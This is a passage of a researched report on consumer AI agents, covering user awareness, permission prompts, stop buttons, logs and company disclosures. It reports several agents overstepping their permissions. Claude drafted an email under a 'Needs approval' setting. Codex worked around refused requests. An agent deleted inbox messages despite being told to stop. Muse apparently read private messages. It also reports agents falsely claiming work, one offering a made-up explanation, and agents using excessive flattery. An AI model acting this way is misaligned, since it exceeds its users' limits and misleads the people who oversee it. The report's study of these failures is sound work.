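Mittal and colleagues collected the largest set of such reports. They gathered 163,487 posts about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to identify 4,367 in which an agent had handled a job in a way its user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds in a scheme they call MANDATE.

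Several kinds of failure involve the scope of the agent's authority. In 7.5% of the failures, the agent did work outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In a further 10.3%, it falsely reported what it had done, such as claiming to have updated 15 files when one was unchanged. These false reports make the other failures harder to find, since the easiest way for a user to check on an agent is to ask it.

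The percentages describe complaints on Reddit, mostly from programmers, and the language model found only about two thirds of the failures in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how often agents fail. They then ran a survey to learn how people experience these failures.

The 73 people in that survey used agents frequently. Each read short scenarios about five kinds of failure and rated how serious each kind was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind. The kinds they rated more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. They rated both getting around a security control and taking a consequential step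 without asking as serious and hard to notice.

These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and a failure may seem more serious because it sounds hidden. The researchers didn't test whether participants would notice such a failure. Participants' accounts of their own experience are also limited, because people can only report failures they noticed. Only one of the 14 people who rated leaks of private information reported experiencing one. Leaks may be that rare, or most of them may go unnoticed. Participants reported more experience of the kinds of failure they rated as easier to notice, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

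People have trouble recalling even the failures they have noticed. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Once participants had read the scenarios, each type was familiar to at least one of them from experience. The most striking example was excessive flattery or apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted, although 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. A survey that asks "has software ever done something you did not authorise?" would therefore get too many "no" answers.

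Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem, since about three quarters of the 73 people worked in software engineering or research. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, likewise concludes that practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. When an agent works in the background, they and other users have much less information from which to understand it.

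### When the software starts it

Robb, the students and the Reddit users all began by giving an agent a job. Many agentic features in familiar products start without such a request. Alexa+ arrived on some people's speakers before they asked for it, and the fourth version of Ruth's email program answers the plumber while she is asleep.

*Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) compared people's responses to user-invoked delegation, where the person decides to hand over a task, and technology-invoked delegation, where the system decides. Pochampally and colleagues summarise the findings as suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves, and that delegation started by the system can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when something seems to limit one's freedom. For example, a driver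 who would happily have taken the motorway may refuse if the satnav switches to that route without the driver's approval.

That finding suggests that providers who use defaults will meet some resistance, and the Reddit complaints about Alexa+ sound like examples of it. But people can only resist a change they have noticed. If Ruth doesn't know that her program is answering her mail, she won't feel that it has taken anything from her.

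Research on how people feel about system-initiated delegation can't show how many users know it has happened, because participants in a typical experiment see the system take the task or offer to take it. Otherwise they would have nothing to respond to.

### Knowing about AI is not the same as knowing what it does

Surveys of the general public include people who are missing from the studies of agents. The most recent large one, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), covered 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Of these, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022.

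Pew also asked people how often they interact with AI, and 36% said at least several times a day, 30% said between about once a day and several times a week, and 34% said less often. Someone who uses a navigation app, a spam filter and a video site every day but doesn't think of them as AI could sincerely put herself in the last group. The answers measure how often people believe they use AI, and finding out how many are wrong would require a record of what they actually use.

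Answers to another Pew question hint at why they might be. Asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29% of respondents named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Only 3% named search engines, although the large ones have used AI for years. If people picture AI as a separate program they open and talk to, they may not look for it in a word processor they bought ten years ago. About half of the adults in the survey did not use chatbots, and some of them may believe they have avoided AI altogether.

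Testing people is a better way to measure their awareness, because it can reveal mistakes they don't know they are making. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, an older survey, tested whether people could identify which everyday products and services use AI. Many could recognise common examples, but fewer got all six right. The test covers only the presence of AI, however, and a person can know that her email program has AI in it without knowing that the AI sends messages.

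People are often unsure whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed 503 people chosen to represent the British population, and 301 remembered an occasion when they could not tell whether they were dealing with an AI or a human. They were in the position of Robb's buyer, who received a friendly message in the name of a man who had not written it. The owner of an account that sends messages in the background doesn't even have a conversation to judge by.

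In *The AI Invisibility Effect*, Kraishan (2026) tried to measure users' awareness of AI features by analysing about 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular phone apps. Of the apps, 47.4% had AI features, but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concludes that users are often unaware of AI features when they operate.

The gap between those two figures is weak evidence for that conclusion. The first is a share of apps and the second a share of reviews, so they would not match even if every user were fully informed. People also leave out most of what they know when they review an app. Few reviews of banking apps mention encryption, and a reviewer who writes "it sorts my photos beautifully" may know how it does so. Kraishan detected mentions of AI with a list of 74 terms, which would miss that review. In addition, many features counted as AI, such as recommendations, take no action for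 the user.

### Who is missing from the studies

The studies of agents all leave out the people who matter most for unwitting delegation, those who do not know they are using an agent. The students received written instructions to use one. Mittal and colleagues invited only people who often delegate to agents, because they needed participants who could judge the failures. Wheeler and colleagues gave everyone a definition of an AI agent before the first scenario. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on permission settings, focuses on people without software backgrounds, but they too know that they are supervising an agent.

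Participants in these studies necessarily knew that the agent existed, so the studies can't be used to estimate how often users are unaware of one. They do provide some evidence about how users misjudge an agent's scope.

It is unclear whether ordinary users make more of these mistakes than experts do. An ordinary user probably knows less about what an agent can do, but she may also use it less and connect it to fewer accounts. Experts may well make more mistakes of scope than beginners because they delegate more. Robb's confidence with new technology contributed to his trouble, and a nervous seller might never have pressed "always allow". As for the wish for approval, Pochampally and colleagues expect people who are less comfortable with AI to want confirmation at least as strongly as their students did, which seems likely.

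The samples almost certainly understate how many users don't know that a feature exists at all, though by how much is a guess. People who read Reddit forums about AI hear of new features earlier than someone who opens Word twice a month.

No study found for this report measures whether ordinary users know about an agentic feature that is on by default in a product they already have, though one may exist. The closest work examines the products rather than their users. *Imposing AI* (2025), for example, documents AI features that companies switch on by default, such as a summary field that the note-taking program Notion includes in new databases. Finding out whether users know about these features would require asking them.

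### An experiment that would fill the gap

Such a study would not be especially difficult with a provider's help. Suppose an email program is about to gain a feature that can answer routine messages. Researchers could randomly assign 1,200 people who have used the program for at least a year to three groups of 400. The first group would get the feature switched on with the company's usual notice. The second would also get it switched on, but would first see a short demonstration of it sending a message. The third would have to switch it on themselves. Groups of this size would give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 50% awareness in one group and 60% in another.

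After a month, the researchers would ask everyone about the email program, without mentioning AI or agents in the invitation. Participants would start with a list of features and tick the ones they believe their program has. The list would include a few plausible inventions, because some people tick anything that sounds modern. If 60% tick the real feature and 30% tick an invented one, the share who actually know about it is probably closer to 43%. (That assumes that people who don't know tick the real feature as often as the invented one. The calculation is then (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30).)

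To find out whether people know that the feature takes actions, researchers could show them an incoming message from a plumber and ask what the program will do with it. The answers could include suggesting a reply, sending one after asking, and sending one without asking. To find out whether people know which actions the feature can take, the researchers could list ten, such as accepting a price or giving out a home address, and ask the same question about each. They would then compare the answers with each person's settings. They should count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a person who wrongly believes the program will ask first is in much more danger than one who wrongly believes it won't.

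The researchers would have to get the facts about what the program did from its own records, because people are poor judges even of their own deliberate use of AI. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. With the records, the researchers could show people a message that the program had sent and ask whether they had known about it. This would also avoid the memory problem that Mittal and colleagues found.

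The study's questions would teach people that the feature exists, so researchers who wanted to track awareness over time would need new participants for each round. During the study, the feature should be able to send only harmless replies, and only to correspondents who have agreed to take part. At the end, the researchers should tell everyone exactly what it did. An ethics board would probably require both the limits and the disclosure. For a shared device such as a kitchen speaker, the sample should also include the rest of the household.

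If people in the default-on groups knew about the feature nearly as often as those who had switched it on themselves, there would be much less reason to worry about defaults. If the demonstration removed most of the difference in awareness, providers could keep the default and improve the notice. If even the people who had opted in believed, like Robb, that the program would ask before giving out their address, a better notice would not be enough, and the program would have to ask.

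Providers may not want to run this study, but outsiders could run a cheaper version without them. They could ask a representative sample of people what Word, Chrome or Alexa can do on their own devices, then have them open the settings and report what they find. This would give a first estimate of how many people have an agentic feature they don't know about, though it would not show what causes the mistakes.

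## Can users see, stop and undo what the feature does?

Matt Robb, the reviewer whose address Muse gave to a buyer, had pressed "always allow", so he never saw a request he could refuse. People who delegate to software can control it by answering permission prompts before it acts, by watching it work and stopping it, or by checking a log afterwards and undoing what it did. They can do these things only if they know the feature is there. Even then, the controls often work less well than users would expect from the buttons.

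### Before: permission prompts

In the early 2010s, Android phones showed people a list of the permissions an app wanted before they installed it. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that people paid limited attention to these lists and had a limited understanding of them. The lists at least named fixed things, such as the camera or the contacts. An AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, so the user has to judge both what an action would do and whether it fits the task.

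Many people who use agents at work don't seem to read approval requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 in 2026. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

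Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that people approve 93% of the prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They treat this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people accept requests because there are so many of them. The figure alone can't show this, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if the agent nearly always asked for something sensible. To tell care from habit, researchers need to test users with requests known to fall outside the task.

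Yan built an experiment around such requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Each of 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, served the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. They included reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

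Some participants had to approve or refuse every action. For others, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant for a decision, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
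|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even participants who saw a prompt for every action let through two in five of the actions that nobody had requested. Those who wrote their own rules let through the most. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically.

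The rules settled very little, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. "Ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it postpones the decision and people then tended to say yes. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three schemes.

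Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the user might want it. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Among the people who approved every action themselves, 30 of 34 allowed the call, and plenty of real travellers would welcome it. Without it, the share of overreach they blocked rises from 60% to 68%. Participants also weren't risking their own money or messages. The gap between standing rules and approving every action is the firmer result, because the gap between standing rules and automatic review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

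### What a month of prompts would catch

Suppose Ruth's email program asks her to approve 30 actions a day for 30 days, and one in 50 is unwanted. That makes 900 actions, 18 of them unwanted. If she catches 60% of the unwanted ones, she stops about 11 and lets about 7 through. If she presses "always allow" on the first morning, all 18 go through.

The 30 prompts, the 30 days and the one in 50 are assumptions. The 60% is close to the result for Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action, but applying it to Ruth is also an assumption. They faced seven bad requests out of 18 in about eleven minutes. Hers are much rarer and come between other things she is trying to do, so she may well catch a smaller share. If she caught only 30%, nearly 13 would pass. But she might be more careful because the mailbox is her own.

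Ruth would approve almost 99% of her prompts even if she caught most of the bad ones, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviews prompts.

The prompts also take time to answer, about eight seconds per decision for Yan's participants. At that pace, Ruth would spend nearly two hours a month answering prompts, or about 11 minutes for each unwanted action she stops. That time is much easier to justify when it prevents the mistaken purchase of a £900 boiler part than when it prevents a misfiled newsletter.

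### Buttons that do something else

The calculation assumes that a prompt appears whenever the settings require one. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested that assumption on five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems.

Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner found a tag in the browser's technical record that marked the action as not needing approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" has no way of knowing which other actions the software will take without asking, and can prevent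 them only by cutting off the tool entirely.

In its ordinary chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked before every action that needed a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which works through a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had a visible setting for automatic review, which was off by default.

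These products change quickly, so some of the faults may be gone by now. The wider problem is harder to fix, because users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions they couldn't see. The 21 research proposals don't offer a finished alternative. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and none combined little work for the user with precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on AI.

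### When to ask during a long task

An agent that works for ten minutes could ask the user to check its work at every step or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled where to place checks so that the expected total time is shortest. Each check takes the user a few seconds. If she skips one, the agent may build on a mistake, and she then has to find the first wrong step, correct it and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. The model calculates the expected total from how long each of these takes and how likely a step is to be correct.

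Small error rates add up over a long task. In one eight-step shopping task, each step had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the agent got all eight right only about a third of the time (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34).

Forty-eight people from a university then supervised simulated agents, in most trials with a planted mistake. With checks along the way, a task took an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early mistakes, where the checks shortened the task by about 29%. When the mistake came late, they made the task about 4.5% longer.

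The success rates are for 2025 agents, and under the model, more reliable agents would need fewer checks. But the model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which Ruth's program can't do with an email to the plumber. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### During: watching and stopping

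Most agents show their progress, such as a list of steps or a live view of the browser, but this helps only while somebody is watching. Before their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use real agents, and six said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to check. One said that if she had to check every step, she would rather do the job herself.

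Software practitioners differ in how closely they watch agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring; respondents could choose both. When an agent displays its reasoning, 42% sometimes skip it because they lack time, are tired, or have too much of it to read.

A stop button may also stop less than the user expects. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes two Stop buttons for the agent Gemini Spark. The one in Chrome's side panel stops only the web browsing. Gemini then tries to continue the task, perhaps with a remote browser or a different tool, though it may give up. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click the one in Spark's text box.

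Suppose Ruth asks Spark to book a hotel, sees that it has picked the wrong city and clicks Stop in the side panel. The task may still be running on one of Google's computers, even though the pages on her screen have stopped moving and she reasonably thinks it is over. Closing the laptop may not end the task either, because Spark can switch to a remote browser when the user's device is unavailable.

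The problem with this design is that two buttons with the same name do different things, and the weaker one has the more visible effect. There is still a reasonable case for it. Someone who stops the browsing to get her browser back may still want the hotel, and people like agents partly because they can keep working after the laptop is closed. Google also says that Spark asks before each task that involves browsing, and that Gemini aims to ask before it sends messages or submits forms.

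Users who refuse a prompt may not know whether the agent has respected the limit they meant to set. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault, after which it stopped asking and continued another way. That may have been harmless, since there is often another permissible way to do the job, but he couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within his limit. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users refuse either a single action ("don't open that file") or a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

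Typing "stop" is less dependable than pressing a button, because the typed word is one more instruction for the model to interpret. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Many everyday actions, though, leave almost no time to interrupt them. Ruth's program sends an email in about a second, so the plumber would have his answer by the time a progress display appeared.

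### After: logs, undo and withdrawal

A log lets users check what happened when they weren't watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 46% wanted to see more clearly which files and other resources it had used. Many of these people also skip the information they already get, so a longer log wouldn't necessarily help. A log that put sent messages and deleted files at the top would probably help them more than a list of every click.

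In Chrome, the sites that Gemini visits appear in the browsing history with a special icon, and the conversation appears on a separate activity page. When Spark uses a remote browser, Google stores that browsing data separately too. A user who knows what to look for can find much of the record, but may have to look in several places.

The log also has to come from something other than the agent's own account of its work. Mittal and colleagues found that agents sometimes report work they haven't done. A mail server's list of sent emails is much better evidence than an assistant's report that it sent only one.

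Undo works well for changes that stay inside the user's own files. She can restore an earlier version of a document, or recover a deleted photograph if there is a backup. Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts should tell users whether an action is reversible, and how. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and suggests systems in which an agent takes tentative actions before it has approval and rolls them back if the user later refuses. That could work well for moving files or rearranging a private calendar, but not for a message already sent, such as Ruth's reply to the plumber.

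Withdrawing access is easy in some products. Chrome users can remove the sites that Gemini may sign in to, or switch off its browsing. But when Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old one kept it and remained available in the history.

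Even when users succeed in withdrawing access, they limit only what the agent can read from then on. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent given access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history in less than a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. For example, users of OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information already received. Users have to ask for deletion separately, and their rights depend on where they live. The friends and relatives whose messages are in the inbox may not know that there is any data to delete.

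### Did Muse read a columnist's messages?

*Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces The Verge's account of how Jason Aten, the *Inc.* columnist, discovered that Muse had information from his private messages. Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app. When he asked how it had that information, Muse replied that it had seen previews in his notifications and hadn't read his message history, but it had no good explanation of how it received the previews.

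Meta denied that Muse had read anything without permission. *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the steps described by David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division. The user first has to grant Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read almost everything stored on the computer. She can't choose how much access Muse has to Messages until that setting is on. She also has to confirm the change on the Mac, and Muse restarts. Singleton argued that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around the Mac's own protection. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off at the time.

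In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of Meta's defence. He added code to his own Mac app that tried to read the stored messages, and the Mac blocked it. When he tried to reach them through another program that might already have access, a prompt appeared that Aten would presumably have noticed. Reece concludes that Muse probably can't read the messages without permission, and that its story about notifications was made up.

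Reece's tests are good evidence against the two routes he tried, but they can't show how Aten's Mac was set up that day. As Reece says, it is very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. If the Mac had kept a record of which app read which data and when, it might have settled what happened in minutes. Aten instead had to rely on an explanation from Muse, which can produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

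In November, Meta's own employees complained too. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report on internal posts in which employees described Muse reading chats in Signal, a private messaging app, and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. Their posts don't settle Aten's case, because the employees may have granted access that he says he never gave, but they make it harder to blame every surprise on customers who misread a setting.

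### Apple changes the switch

On 2 October 2026, two days after the press reported Meta's denial, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It named no developer. Apple had intended the permission for programs such as backup software, which need to copy everything. According to *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026), Apple warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose users' emails, messages and browsing history without their fully understanding the risk. As agents become more capable, Apple wrote, "the risks associated with this level of access will grow substantially".

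The new controls appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 in mid-November. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), the default button when a user adds an app is now "Choose Folders". To give the app access to everything, she has to click "Bypass System Protections", press a red button for each type of data at risk, turn the access on, enter her password and confirm again. A warning sign then stays beside the app in the settings. Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others, so that users can pick particular apps.

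This design asks the user to decide once for each app, which is better than interrupting her 30 times a day because she has less chance to develop a habit of clicking through. It also makes the narrow choice easier than the broad one. Viticci (2026), a frequent Mac user, gives a verdict in the title of *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

Tsai is more critical. An app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones it has received, so the developer has to write instructions and hope people follow them. Some users may give up and choose full access. Permissions that people granted before the update also stay in force, so someone who gave Muse full access in September would keep it without having gone through any of the new warnings.

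Apple's controls also cover only what is on the Mac. An agent that reads Ruth's email through her web account doesn't need Full Disk Access.

### Fewer prompts or better ones

A provider could keep prompts for actions that are hard to undo and let the rest go ahead without one. If five of Ruth's 30 daily actions are hard to undo and the other assumptions stay the same, 3 of the 18 unwanted actions in a month would be hard to undo and 15 would be reversible.

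| Arrangement | Prompts a month | Time spent answering | Reversible mistakes that pass | Lasting mistakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 900 | About 2 hours | 6 | 1.2 |
| Prompt only when hard to undo | 150 | About 20 minutes | 15 | 1.2 |
| Standing permission for everything | 0 | None | 15 | 3 |

Prompting Ruth only for actions that are hard to undo protects her just as well against lasting mistakes and takes a sixth of the time. However, it lets through nine more reversible mistakes, which she has to notice before she can undo them. This looks like a good tradeoff for most people if there is a readable log.

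Yan's experiment gives no support for the idea that people pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer. Participants with automatic review saw ten prompts instead of 18, with all the overreach still among them, and they blocked no more of it than those who saw all 18. But an eleven-minute session is too short to show much about fatigue over a month.

Software would also have to recognise which actions are serious. Yan tested a language model that sorted an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Yan concludes that such a model isn't reliable enough to be the only barrier.

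A preview is the most informative kind of prompt because it shows the actual message or purchase. It would have shown Robb his own address in the reply to the buyer, and most students in the study of delegation regret wanted one. Previews also take the longest to answer, since reading a whole email takes more than the eight seconds in the calculation, so they make most sense for messages to new people and for anything involving money.

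Separate switches for reading and acting hardly interrupt the user, since she sets them only once. She could let an assistant read her calendar but not change it. Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. That preference is sensible when the worry is a deleted file, but reading is also irreversible, as Bagheri's credit card example shows. A system that asks only before irreversible actions should therefore ask before an agent first opens somebody's private messages, even if it will only read them. Among the same practitioners, 59% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information, yet an agentic feature in an email program has access to email from the start.

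Standing permissions could also be narrower. Yan suggests that, after several approvals of messages to the same person, the software might offer a rule for that person alone and keep asking about strangers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, takes this idea further. They surveyed 205 people about when they would let an agent use or share their data, and designed a model to predict such decisions so that the software could make them. This would remove many prompts, but if people approved requests because they were tired of being asked, the model would learn to approve similar ones. Yan's version is safer because the user has to confirm each new rule.

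Yan also suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user could cancel it, and a chance to undo it afterwards. People at their screens would lose almost no time, but Ruth, asleep at ten past six, would miss the countdown. Her program could hold its replies until she next opened it, but then the plumber would have to wait until breakfast for an answer.

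## What do companies tell users, and where do they say it?

A Stop button is no use to Ruth if she doesn't know that her email program sends replies, and she depends on the company that makes the feature for most of what she can learn about it. Before she delegates anything, she needs to know six things: that the feature acts on her behalf, what it can access, when it will check with her, whether it is already on, how to stop it and undo what it did, and who bears the loss if it goes wrong.

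Missing just one of these can cause trouble. The man who booked a table for four when he only wanted to check whether there was room didn't know that his browser's assistant could take actions. Matt Robb knew that Muse could, but he was wrong about when it would ask. Some Prime members didn't know that Alexa+ was already on.

Where a company discloses a fact affects who sees it. A message in the product reaches whoever is using it at that moment, including a guest who doesn't own the account. An email reaches the account holder, if they open it. A help page reaches people who look for it, and someone who doesn't know a feature exists has no reason to look. Hardly anyone probably reads the terms of service until something has gone wrong.

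### Four products compared

The table shows where four companies give each fact. It covers Google's help page for auto browse, Microsoft's April 2026 announcement of the new Copilot, Amazon's product page for Alexa+, and Meta's launch statement for Muse, *Introducing Muse* (2026), along with the emails and settings described in earlier sections. "Not there" means the fact isn't on that page, though the company may give it on a setup screen or in the terms.

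| Fact | Chrome auto browse | Copilot in Office | Alexa+ | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it acts | In the product, before each task; help page | Announcement | Product page | Launch statement |
| What it can reach | Help page | Announcement, vaguely | Product page, in part | In the product, when connecting apps; launch statement |
| When it will ask | In the product, as each request appears; help page | Not there | Not there | Launch statement, by example |
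| Whether it is already on | Not there | Announcement | Email to some Prime members | Launch statement (people have to start using it) |
| How to stop it | In the product; help page | Help page, for switching it off | Not there | Launch statement, for disconnecting apps |
| How to reverse what it did | Not there | Announcement, without steps | Not there | Not there |
| Who bears a loss | Help page | Not there | Not there | Terms |

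Google does best on timing. Auto browse shows the user a plan and starts the task only when she clicks "Start Task". If she wanted a list of hotels and the plan is to book one, she can find out before the task begins.

She has to go to a help page of about 2,000 words for the rest. There she can learn that auto browse has access to every site she has signed in to, and that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share her personal information with them. Auto browse can also use sites whose apps she has never connected to Gemini. If she has her email open in Chrome, auto browse may be able to get into it, even if she has deliberately kept Gemini disconnected from her email and assumes it can't get in.

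Google also lists Gemini's possible mistakes on that page, including "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission", even though Gemini may hand over to the user for the last step of a payment. Google makes the user responsible for such results on the same page.

Microsoft's announcement states clearly that Copilot takes actions and that this is the new default. It is much less clear about what Copilot can access. It mentions only "your work signals", and an employee can't tell from that phrase whether Copilot reads her email. It also doesn't explain when Copilot will ask before changing something.

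On its product page, Amazon describes at length what Alexa+ can order and book, but not whether it checks with the customer before it orders dinner. It may always check, but customers can't learn that from the page. Amazon also gives the command for upgrading to Alexa+ but not the one for going back, which is an odd omission for a product that some members received without asking.

Meta is the plainest of the four about what its product does: "It doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work." It is less precise about permission, promising that Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". A Marketplace message agreeing to a pickup is neither, so a seller can't tell whether it counts as a sensitive action.

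According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has previously authorised. Someone who read only the launch statement would have had good reason to expect another request for approval, as Robb did.

Meta's warnings are also easier to find for people who read technical posts. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and admits that letting the software run unattended on Meta employees' inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta estimates that the post takes 20 minutes to read. The launch statement, which is written for a general audience, has no comparable sentence.

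The launch statement mentions protection for purchases that Muse makes through Link, a payment service, covering damaged or lost items, price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. A free return would help if Muse bought the wrong shoes, but not if it sold a keyboard for $100 too little. The user has to read the terms of service to find out who is liable for a mistake like that, and the answer depends on where she lives. *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) compared the British and American terms and found that Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), Meta had revised the British terms in talks with the competition regulator, which did not detail the changes.

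None of the four companies explains on these pages how to reverse an action that has already affected somebody else. Such actions often cannot be reversed, which a user would want to know beforehand.

### The Gemini email of June 2025

In June 2025 Google told Android users by email that from 7 July Gemini would "help you use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp, and Utilities on your phone". The change would apply whether the Gemini Apps Activity setting was on or off.

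Many readers thought this meant Gemini would access their apps even if they had opted out. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) asked whether the assistant would read or send messages and look at call logs for those users. Google had told users to turn off any features they didn't want on the "Apps settings page", but didn't explain how. The link in the email reportedly led to a general privacy page that didn't explain much. Users had less than two weeks before the change.

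Google then explained that the Gemini Apps Activity setting controlled how it used people's data. With the setting off, Google would not review their chats or use them to improve its AI models. The change let people who had turned it off still ask Gemini to send messages, start calls and set timers. "This update is good for users," Google wrote, and gave the address of a separate page where they could disconnect Gemini from their apps. Android Authority updated its article to tell readers there was "no major reason to worry".

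That was mostly fair about data, although Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours even with Gemini Apps Activity off. But some readers were worried about what Gemini could do, and they were partly right. Android Authority's *Google clears the air about that Gemini email* (2025) explains that until July, the same setting controlled both data and actions, so turning it off also disabled Gemini's connection to apps such as Phone and WhatsApp.

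Suppose a woman had turned the setting off a year earlier to keep Gemini out of her messages. After 7 July, the setting would still be off, but it would no longer keep Gemini out. To block it again, she would have to find another setting that she had never needed before.

Google's sentence was accurate, and separating the two functions was reasonable. People who want to dictate texts while driving no longer have to let Google use their chats. Google's examples also suggest that Gemini acts in these apps when the user asks, and so would not text the woman's friends on its own. The email was misleading because Google described the new arrangement without mentioning the old one. A reader who knew that "off" had kept Gemini out of her apps would naturally conclude that Google was overriding her choice.

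Google could have written to the people who had the setting off: "You turned off Gemini Apps Activity. Until now, that also stopped Gemini from making calls and sending messages. From 7 July it won't. To keep these features off, tap here." This is hardly longer than the original, but it tells people which of their choices is affected and how.

The controls for what Gemini stores and which apps it can use were still in separate menus when Morgan wrote *Google Gemini is tracking your data*, a guide for Which?, the British consumer organisation. On the phone he used, Gemini had links to apps including WhatsApp, Spotify and Messages. He advises people who disable Gemini entirely to check that it is still off after major system updates, because an update might turn it back on.

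### "You stay in control"

Microsoft promises Copilot's users that "you stay in control". Google uses "You're in control" as a heading on its help page, and Meta writes that "each person stays in control of their Muse". The companies mean quite different things by "control".

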